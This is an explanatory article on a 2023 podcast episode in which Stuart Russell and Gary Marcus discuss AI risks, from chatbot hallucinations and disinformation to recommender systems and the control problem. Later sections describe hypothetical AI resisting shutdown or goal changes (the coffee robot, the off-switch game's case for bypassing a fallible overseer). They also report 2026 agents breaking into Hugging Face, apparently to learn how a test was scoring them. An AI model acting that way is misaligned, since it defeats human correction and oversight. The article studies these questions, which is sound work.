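# "The Trouble with AI": Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus on Sam Harris's Making Sense, March 2023

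## The March 2023 episode, its speakers and its setting

On 7 March 2023 the American author and neuroscientist Sam Harris published episode 312 of his podcast, Making Sense, a conversation about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). His guests were Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and entrepreneur. Marcus worried most about unreliable software that the public was already using, while Russell worried most that far more capable software, which nobody had yet built, would pursue the wrong goals.

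Harris hosts a three-way discussion with Russell and Marcus. Podknife's directory entry, *The Trouble with AI* (2023), lists a running time of 1 hour, 26 minutes and 59 seconds. That is probably the free version, since the podcast's own feed, Making Sense (2023), offers full-length episodes to subscribers. Harris opened with remarks on public trust and the paradox of expertise, according to Summify's *The Trouble with AI*, a machine-made summary. He complained that prominent people can sway the public in an emergency with opinions on subjects they have no training in, such as vaccine safety or geopolitics.

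### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The same system could do accounts, learn an unfamiliar board game and plan a funeral without an engineer rebuilding it between tasks. Narrow AI does only one kind of task, though it may do it extremely well. An example is a chess computer that can beat the world champion but do nothing else.

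Deep learning is the method behind most of the AI that people had encountered by 2023. Engineers use large amounts of data to train artificial neural networks, which are made of many layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes a result to the next layer. Training adjusts those weights a little after each batch of examples to bring the network's answers closer to the right ones. A photo app that finds pictures of the family dog works this way. Programmers didn't write its rule for recognizing dogs and can't read that rule by inspecting the app, which matters to both guests' arguments.

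A large language model is a deep learning system trained to predict text, much as a phone keyboard suggests the next word. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, does this on a far larger scale. Given a request for a letter to a landlord, it produces a likely next piece of text, adds that to what it has so far, and repeats until the letter is done. OpenAI also tuned the model on people's ratings of its answers so that it would reply helpfully rather than just continue the text. Likely text can be false, and a false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

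The control problem is how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves, and so avoid ending up like cattle on a farm. Cattle are stronger than the farmer, but the farmer decides where they live and when they die, because only the farmer can plan. The farmer can do this without any ill will towards them.

### What they talked about, and in what order

The publisher's page, Making Sense's *The Trouble with AI* (2023), lists the episode's topics, including ChatGPT, what deep learning can't do, how powerful narrow AI has turned out to be, the threat of a "misinformation apocalypse", and the difficulty of getting what people care about into a machine. It also lists the internet's business model, the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), and digital provenance, meaning a verifiable record of where a piece of media came from and how it was altered.

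The later topics concern machines that did not exist in 2023. The guests discussed using AI to control AI, the control problem itself, and emergent goals, which are aims a system develops that nobody gave it. They then discussed whether designers should lock down a machine's core values or program it to be uncertain about what humans value. The last topic listed is the prospect of slowing or stopping AI progress.

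The conversation moved roughly from Marcus's short-term concerns to Russell's long-term ones, but Russell also supplied evidence for the former. According to Summify's summary, he offered one of the better examples of deep learning's limits, the discovery that human players could beat superhuman programs at the board game Go by exploiting a gap in what the programs had learned about the game. He also made the case for digital provenance, according to the same summary.

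This account draws on the publisher's list and the guests' writing and testimony from the time, and uses Summify's summary as a lead to what came up. The summary can attribute a remark to the wrong speaker (its source text spells the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's name "eleazarudkowski"), so this report does not treat its wording as anyone's speech.

### The speakers

Russell wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. It first came out in 1995 (Carnegie Council, 2020), and 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it, according to the podcast's page. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He has also campaigned for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and he developed a seismic monitoring system for the nuclear-test-ban treaty.

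Russell's book *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* appeared in October 2019. The introduction to *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast published on Preposterous Universe, summarizes his argument that engineers should stop building their own goals into computers and instead program them to work out people's goals by observing how people behave. This message was awkward for the profession and for Russell himself, since earlier editions of his own textbook had taught the approach he was now attacking. He presented it to the profession anyway, in a lecture titled "How Not to Destroy the World with AI" at a large AI research conference in New York in early 2020.

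Marcus came to AI from the study of children. His early research asked why a child says "goed" or "breaked". Adults rarely say either, so the child is probably applying a rule for making past tenses where it doesn't belong, rather than copying. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argued against the idea that the mind is one largely undifferentiated neural network. He held that explaining the mind also requires symbol manipulation, meaning operations on abstract placeholders, just as a rule of algebra holds for any number put in for *x*. He was making this argument two decades before ChatGPT and still makes it.

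Marcus has built AI technology as well as criticized it. He founded and ran Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. With the computer scientist Ernest Davis, he wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019), on how to build systems that people can trust. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he explained his criticism in terms of two kinds of knowledge. Bottom-up knowledge comes from correlations in raw data, and he granted that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, was really good at tracking how words relate to one another. Top-down knowledge is about how the world works, including what kinds of things exist, what they can and can't do, and why they do it. He said people combine the two whenever they perceive anything, and he wanted an AI that gave both equal footing.

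Toronto Metropolitan University's *Nature vs Nurture* compares the two 2019 books directly. It interprets Marcus and Davis as sharing Russell's concern but seeing a different problem. Russell worries about control, while they worry that the machine doesn't understand what it is talking about. That is a fair summary of the two positions going into the podcast three and a half years later.

Harris, who is not an AI researcher, has a degree in philosophy from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from the University of California, Los Angeles, and became known for *The End of Faith*, a critique of religion. By March 2023 he had been asking guests about AI for years. Russell first appeared in November 2016, and the page for that episode, Making Sense (2016), lists E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) for discussion, a story in which people depend on a machine for everything and it breaks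 down. Russell returned in April 2019 for Making Sense's *Possible Minds* (2019), alongside the historian of technology George Dyson and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik. All three had contributed to an anthology on AI. The episode ran nearly four hours, according to Edge's *Possible Minds* (2019).

EA Forum's *Sam Harris* lists many other guests over the years, including Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, both known for arguing that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. According to Summify, Harris counted himself among those worried about AI but had also interviewed people who were not. On 22 November 2022, eight days before ChatGPT came out, he released an audio documentary on AI made from old episodes. It was part of a series by the filmmaker Jay Shapiro, which Making Sense (2022) describes.

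Harris's history with AI as a subject probably shaped the conversation. His earlier AI guests had mostly talked about future machines, and Russell, a returning guest, also made an argument about them. Marcus brought up present-day AI.

### Between ChatGPT and GPT-4

The episode came out about fourteen weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022, and one week before it released its next major model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The guests' examples of ChatGPT's mistakes therefore came from the version before GPT-4.

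This affects how much the examples can show. Summify lists one about arithmetic, in which a model failed to generalise to multiplying four-digit numbers even after seeing many worked cases. The example is useful evidence about the systems of early 2023 but a weak forecast, because a later model might get the multiplication right. The proposed explanation, that the network had picked up patterns in the examples without acquiring the procedure for multiplication, is a claim about the method and would apply to the next model as well. For a week in March 2023, it was hard for listeners to separate the limits of current systems from the limits of the method.

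In March 2023, the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, and the United States had no general statute on AI. Companies could release a new language model to the public more or less when they chose.

### Common ground, and two disputes

Russell and Marcus agreed on that last point. Both thought that the AI systems of the time had serious flaws, that companies were releasing them too fast, and that governments were regulating them too little. Russell said on the World Economic Forum's podcast, "We're just releasing these systems onto hundreds of millions of unsuspecting people." According to Summify, he wanted an equivalent for algorithms of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before anyone can sell them.

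They also agreed that people might lose control of advanced AI. This was less predictable, because a critic of deep learning like Marcus could easily have argued that machines that don't understand the world can't take it over. In a later interview on The Good Fight, the political scientist Yascha Mounk's podcast, Marcus said that the industry was on the wrong path to superintelligent AI and that superior AI, once it did arrive, might seriously threaten humanity. These claims are compatible, since a person can think a company is taking the wrong approach to building superintelligent AI and still not want it to succeed.

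The guests disagreed first about whether present methods lead to AGI. Summify records doubts about deep learning from both men, so the difference seems to be one of degree, and of how much each man's case depended on those doubts being right. Marcus's warnings about unreliable products apply just as much if deep learning stalls. Russell's warning requires only that some method eventually leads to AGI, but how soon it becomes urgent depends a good deal on whether deep learning does.

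The other, more fundamental dispute is over whether more reliable AI would be safe. Marcus and Davis had written in *Rebooting AI*, as quoted by Toronto Metropolitan University, that "the cure for risky AI is better AI", by which they meant AI that genuinely understands the world. According to Summify, Marcus suggested on the podcast that interpretable systems would help, and Russell replied that a highly competent and reliable system still poses a control problem.

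Two hypothetical satnavs illustrate the disagreement between Marcus and Russell. The first sometimes sends drivers into a river. Marcus's remedy, a system that knows what rivers are, would make it safer. The second makes no mistakes, but its makers told it only to minimise journey times, and it sends heavy lorries past a primary school at half past eight every morning. Making it more reliable would not help, because the fault lies in the instruction. Marcus could answer that a machine with real common sense would know about schools and children. Russell would reply that it could know about them and still give them no weight.

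## Gary Marcus's case: unreliable AI in wide use

In early 2023, Marcus was worried about unreliable AI that the public was already using. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within weeks of its release, according to the introduction to *Gary Marcus on AI and ChatGPT*, a Lux Capital podcast episode from that winter. Less than two weeks after the release, Marcus (2022) argued in *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* that the danger came from a combination of three facts: the systems often get things wrong, anyone can automate them to produce falsehoods in bulk, and they cost almost nothing to run.

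### Why language models make things up

An adapted version of the same essay, Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, explains that language tends to mirror the world, so a system that only predicts likely text is often right. Most text that begins "the capital of France is" continues with "Paris." But predicting text involves no check on whether it is true, and a question with a false premise can lead to a false answer. A chatbot asked why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk might reply that it helps to balance the milk's nutritional content, which would be a reasonable answer to a question about vitamins.

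Hallucinations can also come from combining real things incorrectly. When people asked ChatGPT for their own biography, it often named a plausible college that they had never attended. In the Lux Capital interview, Marcus compared the model to lossy compression, meaning that it keeps the gist of its data but loses track of which details belong together. According to Summify's summary of the Making Sense episode, one example on the podcast was an AI system that reported Elon Musk's death. A great deal has been written about Musk, Tesla cars and fatal crashes, and a system that blurs the connections could combine them into a false report that he had died. Marcus didn't call this lying, because the system has no intent to deceive.

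This seems right for a bare language model, but it fits the products of 2026 less well. Many assistants now search the web before they answer, which is close to Marcus's own proposal to connect language models to databases and other tools for checking facts. Testing is needed to find out how often they still go wrong.

### Access and intelligence

In late March 2023, three weeks after the podcast, Marcus argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that a system needn't be clever to be dangerous. He coined the term "MAI risk" for the risk from "mediocre AI" that is unreliable but widely deployed. By "widely" he meant both how many people use it and how much of the world it can reach. He thought that power mattered more than intelligence and often came down to access, since one idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. He was alarmed that the start-up Adept had just raised $350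 million to let language models operate other software.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a stupid machine must be safe. It is weaker as a claim that intelligence matters less, because a more capable system can gain access that nobody gave it. Marcus himself cited OpenAI's report that a model had tricked a person into solving a Captcha, a test that websites use to keep bots out. People also tend to give software more access as it improves, so intelligence and access will probably rise together.

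### Honest mistakes

A wrong answer from a widely available AI system causes harm when somebody acts on it. At a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Amy Klobuchar described asking ChatGPT to draft a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and where voters should go instead. Nobody had set out to mislead voters, but according to the hearing record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the draft sent them to 1234 Elm Street, a made-up address.

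Such mistakes could do the most damage in medical advice. epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026), a synopsis for doctors, describes a *BMJ Open* audit that asked five chatbots questions on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Of the 250 responses, 49.6% were problematic, with 30% rated "somewhat" problematic and just under 20% "highly" so. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly steer a lay person towards ineffective treatment or harm if they followed it without professional guidance.

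That is a bad result, but the researchers chose subjects where misinformation is common, so it doesn't mean that half of all medical answers are like this. The audit also counted answers that could do harm, without checking whether they had harmed any patients. Meanwhile, the access that worried Marcus has grown. OpenAI has launched ChatGPT Health, which tailors its answers to medical records that users upload. *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, a STAT article by clinical safety researchers, argues that launches like this have made theoretical safety concerns real.

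The best evidence on news comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 media organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. A press release from the EBU (2025) gives the main results:

| Finding | Share of answers |
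|---|---|
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Major accuracy issue | 20% |

People usually quote the 45% figure, but the 20% figure is a better test of Marcus's claim. The 45% includes missing attributions, which are faults that broadcasters have reason to mind, but not hallucinations. Even the 20% covers outdated information as well as invented details. Gemini also raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers.

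The EBU reported that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% on the BBC's own questions, the only ones that allow a comparison with an earlier round. The assistants in the study are now more than a year old, and current ones may well do better. Still, one in five answers had a major accuracy problem even though the assistants could search the web, which is roughly the situation Marcus described. According to Reuters Institute figures that the EBU cites, about 7% of people who get news online used assistants for it in 2025, as did 15% of those under 25.

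### Cheap lies

Marcus treated deliberate deception as a separate problem, because a chatbot's unreliability matters little to someone who wants to spread falsehoods. An independent researcher, Shawn Oakley, asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines "in the style of disinformation". According to Scientific American, the reply cited a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* which had found that the COVID-19 vaccine worked in only about 2 people in 100. ChatGPT had invented both the study and the number. *Misinformation Monitor* (2023), published by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reports a larger test in January 2023, in which ChatGPT produced false or misleading narratives for 80% of the prompts. Some of its answers cited scientific studies that NewsGuard couldn't find, though some also carried warnings about misinformation.

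Marcus thought AI had made it easier to invent one fake study after another. In the Lux Capital interview he distinguished "retail" falsehood, such as one person's untrue blog post, from the "wholesale" kind. Someone can generate a fake vaccine story that cites one journal, then press refresh and get another that cites *The Lancet* and gives a different percentage. A short script could produce a hundred of them in minutes. If millions of copies go out, he said, people will believe some of them.

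Falling cost was central to the "misinformation apocalypse" that the Making Sense page lists among the topics. The cost of paying writers used to limit how much propaganda anyone could put out. Marcus compared the more than $1 million a month that Russian troll farms spent during the 2016 election with the price of a custom-trained language model, which was then under $500,000 and falling. He also pointed to the "firehose of falsehood", the RAND Corporation research institute's name for a Russian propaganda method that relies on volume. The method aims to leave people unsure what to trust, so the stories needn't agree with one another, and a language model's hallucinations do it no harm and may even help.

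The cost comparison is slightly oversimplified. A troll farm's budget presumably covered running accounts and finding an audience as well as writing, and a language model makes only the writing nearly free.

### Testing the forecast

In April 2023 Marcus said in Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023), "I think that the 2024 election is going to be a train wreck." He expected voters to face floods of fake news stories, in many variations, and to end up believing nothing.

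Sceptics doubted this from the start. They argued that there was already far more false material online than anyone could read, so more of it would mostly compete for the same attention. On this view, the spread of a false story is limited by how many people want to believe it and by which accounts or outlets can put it in front of them. More realistic fakes wouldn't change much either, since crude ones already do well with people inclined to believe them.

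A fake photograph of the Pentagon on fire, from May 2023, illustrates both sides of this. It caused a brief dip in the stock market, and Marcus cited it on his own podcast (transcript published by Aventine) to argue that markets and elections were extremely vulnerable. But it was a single image that spread because verified Twitter accounts shared it, so making ten thousand more would have added little.

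Two large experiments from December 2025 measured how well chatbots persuade people who engage with them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and choosing the right instructions raised it by up to 27%. Both mattered more than tailoring the message to the person. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

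Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, *Nature*). A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points.

These are big effects for political persuasion, but they don't refute the sceptics, because the researchers recruited people to talk to the machine, which a propagandist can't easily do. The sceptics' argument is weaker for the popular assistants, because people consult them of their own accord and whoever controls one already has an audience.

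The record from real elections suggests that Marcus's warning was early. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026) reports that this spending, for the US midterms, was over 3,000 times the 2024 total, which puts 2024 at around $60,000. So AI-made advertising barely featured in the election he had warned about. These figures cover only paid ads, though, and he had been thinking mainly of fake news stories. AI-made ads are also not necessarily false. According to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026), some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, while others made deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas.

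Foreign propaganda fits the sceptics' account better. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign, as The Record described in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media, the cheapest thing they made, seem to have drawn little attention. They did better with seven fake journalists, who placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The Russians used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but they also ran a front research centre in Latin America with apparently unwitting local staff, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Most of the work was in getting somebody credible to pass the material on. (OpenAI can only report the campaigns it catches, and the more careful ones may look different.)

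By January 2026 Marcus was putting less weight on persuasion. An *Atlantic* article he co-wrote, excerpted in Portrait of the Dumbass' blog post *{Mis/Dis}information; Maintenance Debt* (2026), describes disinformation as a tremendous weapon mainly for its ability to sow chaos. His 2022 essay had made the same point, so he hadn't simply switched to a new argument. But the claim is hard to test, because trust in news and in elections has many causes and nobody has a good way to isolate AI's share.

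### Provenance

Digital provenance attaches a signed record to a photo or video when somebody takes it, and adds to the record with each edit. Software calculates the signature from the file, so if someone edits the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. On the podcast, Russell favoured watermarking and time-stamping video, according to Summify. In Scientific American, Marcus focused more on people than on files. He wanted stricter checks on user accounts and mandatory systems that let someone prove they are human while staying anonymous.

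Taking a screenshot of a picture is enough to lose its provenance record. Most genuine pictures don't have a record either, so a missing one is little evidence of fakery, and a genuine video with a false caption would pass a provenance check. Provenance records are least useful for text, because anyone can copy the words without the record. Text was what Marcus feared most in early 2023. A coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC has produced a shared technical standard, but in most places its use is voluntary. In the EU, however, the AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the makers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that machines can detect, starting in August 2026 under the original timetable.

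### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

The AI Act also requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with one, unless that is already obvious.

Disclosure can't do much about unintended errors, since everyone who asks ChatGPT about a rash already knows they are talking to an AI. It may not do much about persuasion either, because the voters in the *Nature* experiments knew they were talking to an AI and their views shifted anyway. Propagandists can ignore the rule, and even ordinary American campaigns often leave the label off. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 political videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them carried no disclosure, according to Fortune.

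### Review before release

Marcus's most ambitious proposal was to treat chatbots like new medicines. In the early 2023 essay *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, he and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, suggested that governments pause large-scale releases while letting research continue. A drug company tests a medicine on a few people and then on more, and regulators let the medicine advance only when the evidence is good enough. The essay cites thalidomide as a warning because the drug reached the public under loose oversight and did terrible harm.

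He took the idea to the Senate that May. Senator John Kennedy asked him for specific rules in plain English, and Marcus first proposed a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's for anything released to 100 million people. The company would have to make a safety case arguing that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would examine it. He also wanted public money for research on more trustworthy AI and an agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them.

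Other people at the hearing saw difficulties, according to the U.S. Senate record. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as elections, and no new agency. Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes it hard to regulate by use. This makes it just as hard for a reviewer to approve the tool as a whole. Another problem, illustrated by Marcus's own example of Auto-GPT, is that an agency can't easily recall a program that thousands of people have already copied. Auto-GPT was open-source software that let language models use the internet and read source code, and somebody outside OpenAI built it within weeks of OpenAI releasing the plugins that made it possible.

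Drugs also stay the same after approval, while AI often changes. Stanford Medicine (2025) makes this objection about medical AI, where a tool can change as it learns from new data, and a sepsis alert that works in one hospital may fail in another with different staffing. Approval therefore seems to be only the start, and Marcus's plan partly allows for that. His AI policy slides, on the International Monetary Fund's evaluation website, pair approval before release with government-backed audits afterwards, as he had already suggested to the senators.

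The United States still has no such system. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would require approval before the release of an advanced model, but it has not become law. The bill is closer to what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed at the 2023 hearing, a licence for systems above a certain level of capability. Marcus wanted the number of users to trigger a review. Under a capability threshold, a mediocre chatbot with 100 million users might not need approval.

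## Stuart Russell's case: capable AI with the wrong goals

The safety review that Marcus proposed would mainly catch products that go wrong. Russell worried more about machines that work very well, because a machine that is good at reaching its goal does more damage if the goal is a bad one. His argument has four steps:

1. People build AI systems to pursue fixed objectives.
2. People can't state everything they care about, so the objectives leave things out.
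3. The more capable a machine is, the more effectively it pursues its flawed objective, including at the expense of whatever the objective leaves out.
4. A very capable machine could therefore do catastrophic harm through competence alone, without any malice.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (October 2019), Russell called the practice of giving machines fixed objectives the "standard model" of AI and said it was simply bad engineering. Researchers call an objective misspecified when it leaves out or distorts what people want.

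Suppose a hospital tells a machine to shorten its waiting list. A weak system can only shuffle appointments, so it does little harm. A stronger one might find that the fastest way to shorten the list is to make the referral form so tedious that family doctors stop sending patients. The hospital could forbid that trick after noticing it, but the machine's goal would still reward any other trick that shortened the list.

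The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replied that understanding wouldn't be enough, for the reason the satnav example illustrates. He wrote that a self-driving car doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as its driving improves.

The first step of the argument fits today's chatbots least well. Nobody types a single goal into them, and they learn a good deal about what people care about from their training. But the ratings companies use to tune them are also an objective. They reward answers people like, which may not be true or harmless.

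### Recommender systems and advertising

Russell's present-day example is the recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos each user sees next. Recommender systems also came up on the podcast, according to Summify's summary of Making Sense. A social media company sells its users' attention to advertisers, so it earns more when people stay longer. Its engineers therefore rank posts by how likely each one is to get a click or keep the user viewing for another minute. Netflix also wants people to keep watching but, according to the same summary, its business doesn't depend on misinformation.

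Russell claims that such software can learn to change what people want. It can get more clicks from someone by finding out what the person already likes, or by changing the person so that clicks are easier to get. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) cites Russell for the point that a recommender can predict people better by making them more predictable. Someone with a mild interest in several political issues is hard to predict, while someone furious about one of them may click on almost anything about it. The software could find this pattern by trial and error over enough clicks, without any concept of anger.

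Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) tested this logic in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users whose tastes shifted with what they saw. One recommender learned by trial and error to maximise engagement over the long run, and it drove the users' tastes towards a single spot. A short-sighted one, which optimised only for immediate engagement, did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers scored each recommender by how far it pushed tastes away from where they would have drifted under random recommendations. The long-run recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a third recommender that the researchers had penalised for shifting users' tastes.

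The simulation shows that the incentive exists if people are as malleable as the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind happens in practice. Measuring it is hard because a rise in clicks might mean the software has learned about its users or has changed them.

The best evidence from real users is an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithm engaged more with X and became more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and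 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably.

Taking people off the algorithm, by contrast, had no measurable effect on their opinions. The algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This may help explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no political effect from switching off the algorithm. A researcher on the X experiment told PsyPost (2026) that the shifts among people moved onto the algorithm were small by the usual conventions but had appeared in only seven weeks, whereas people have used these feeds for years.

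This supports half of Russell's claim. A feed can change people's opinions, but the experiment can't show that X's software changed them because doing so gets more clicks. Conservative posts may simply have been more engaging, or the company may have had other aims. The algorithm also had no detectable effect on affective polarisation (hostility between supporters of different parties), one of the harms people most often blame on feeds.

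If the objective is at fault, a different objective should give a better result. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports that ranking Twitter posts by what users said they wanted to see, with some adjustment, greatly reduced the prominence of posts hostile to the other side, though the researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports that, in a controlled experiment, a ranking that combined personalisation with rewards for engagement increased polarisation and consumption of extreme content.

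The largest field test came partly from Russell's centre at Berkeley. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. It tested five alternative rankings, most of which favoured posts likely to bridge political divides. On average, the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than 30 seconds a day, and time on X rose by about 20 seconds.

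So changing the objective helped a little, and the platforms lost little attention. That is some evidence against the view that advertising forces companies to divide people. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and Stray and colleagues expect that a change across a whole platform would have a larger effect, because people who write posts would adapt to it. Even so, no effect measured so far is on the scale of the "disastrous consequences for democratic systems" that Russell wrote about in 2019.

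### The robot that fetches coffee

An instrumental subgoal is something a system pursues because it helps with its main goal. According to Summify, Russell explained on the podcast that self-preservation can arise this way even if nobody programs it in. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stop people from doing that.

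Russell argued about this on Facebook in September 2019 with Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never needed to evolve and so has no survival instinct that would lead it to dominate others.

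Russell answered with a toy model. A robot gets a reward only for delivering coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but the robot can press a button to disable the person before that happens. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the person reaches for the switch. If the robot leaves the button alone, it succeeds 99% of the time, and if it presses the button, it always succeeds. Nothing else affects its reward, so pressing the button is the best plan even if the robot has no survival instinct.

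Zador thought a robot was unlikely to attack people, since people retaliate. He argued that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation could instead put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

LeCun mainly objected that nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Engineers would write safeguards into the objective and add more when they saw bad behaviour, much as societies use laws to correct people and companies. If that failed, a second machine, built only to neutralise the first, could defeat it. He gave his employer, Facebook, as an example of sensible correction, saying it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

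Russell said this supported his argument. Facebook's software wasn't especially clever, but it reached billions of people, and the company had still given it the wrong objective. He added that fossil-fuel companies, which he regards as machines for maximising profit, had outmanoeuvred the societies that were supposed to correct them.

Facebook chose badly and then changed course, so the example supports both men. Their disagreement was about whether people will always be able to change course. LeCun thought it very unlikely that anyone would accidentally build a dangerous machine whose objective nobody could modify. But the coffee argument applies to modification too. If engineers give the robot a new goal tomorrow, it will fetch less coffee, so resisting the change serves its current goal. The X experiment also suggests that switching off a harmful algorithm may not undo its effects on people.

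LeCun made the better point that AI systems of the time couldn't devise new strategies in the real world, because engineers trained them in advance to optimise an objective and they then carried out their task without regard to it. Russell's toy model proves something about a perfect optimiser, but it takes evidence to show how closely any real system resembles one. Real systems have moved closer since 2019, because companies now run AI agents that work towards a goal over many steps.

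In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August report for the evaluation organisation METR, according to which the agents' most common motive was apparently to learn how a test was scoring them rather than to survive. Nobody had given the agents the goal of attacking another company, so the break-in fits Russell's account of subgoals well. It is much weaker evidence for self-preservation, the subgoal he stresses most. METR has also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, so it would be hard to blame the problem on one firm's stupidity.

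### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is a machine that aims at whatever people want, but starts out unsure what that is and learns from their behaviour. This remedy is on the Making Sense list of topics. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), another paper Russell co-wrote, works out how this design would affect a machine's reasons for keeping its off switch.

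In the game, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person in charge, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The paper uses general formulas, but a made-up case can illustrate them. The robot estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −10.

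| Robot's choice | If the action is good (70%) | If the action is bad (30%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who always judges rightly | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Deferring is worth the most because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore gains from leaving the switch alone, as anyone would from a free and accurate second opinion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

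People make mistakes, so suppose the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*. The value of deferring becomes 0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 10 × *e* = 7 − 10*e*. At *e* = 0.3 this is 4, the same as acting at once. Above that, the robot does better, by its own estimate, if it bypasses the person.

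A machine should sometimes prevent a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the toddler an off switch. Assuming that people err at a fixed rate is also cruder than their model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake.

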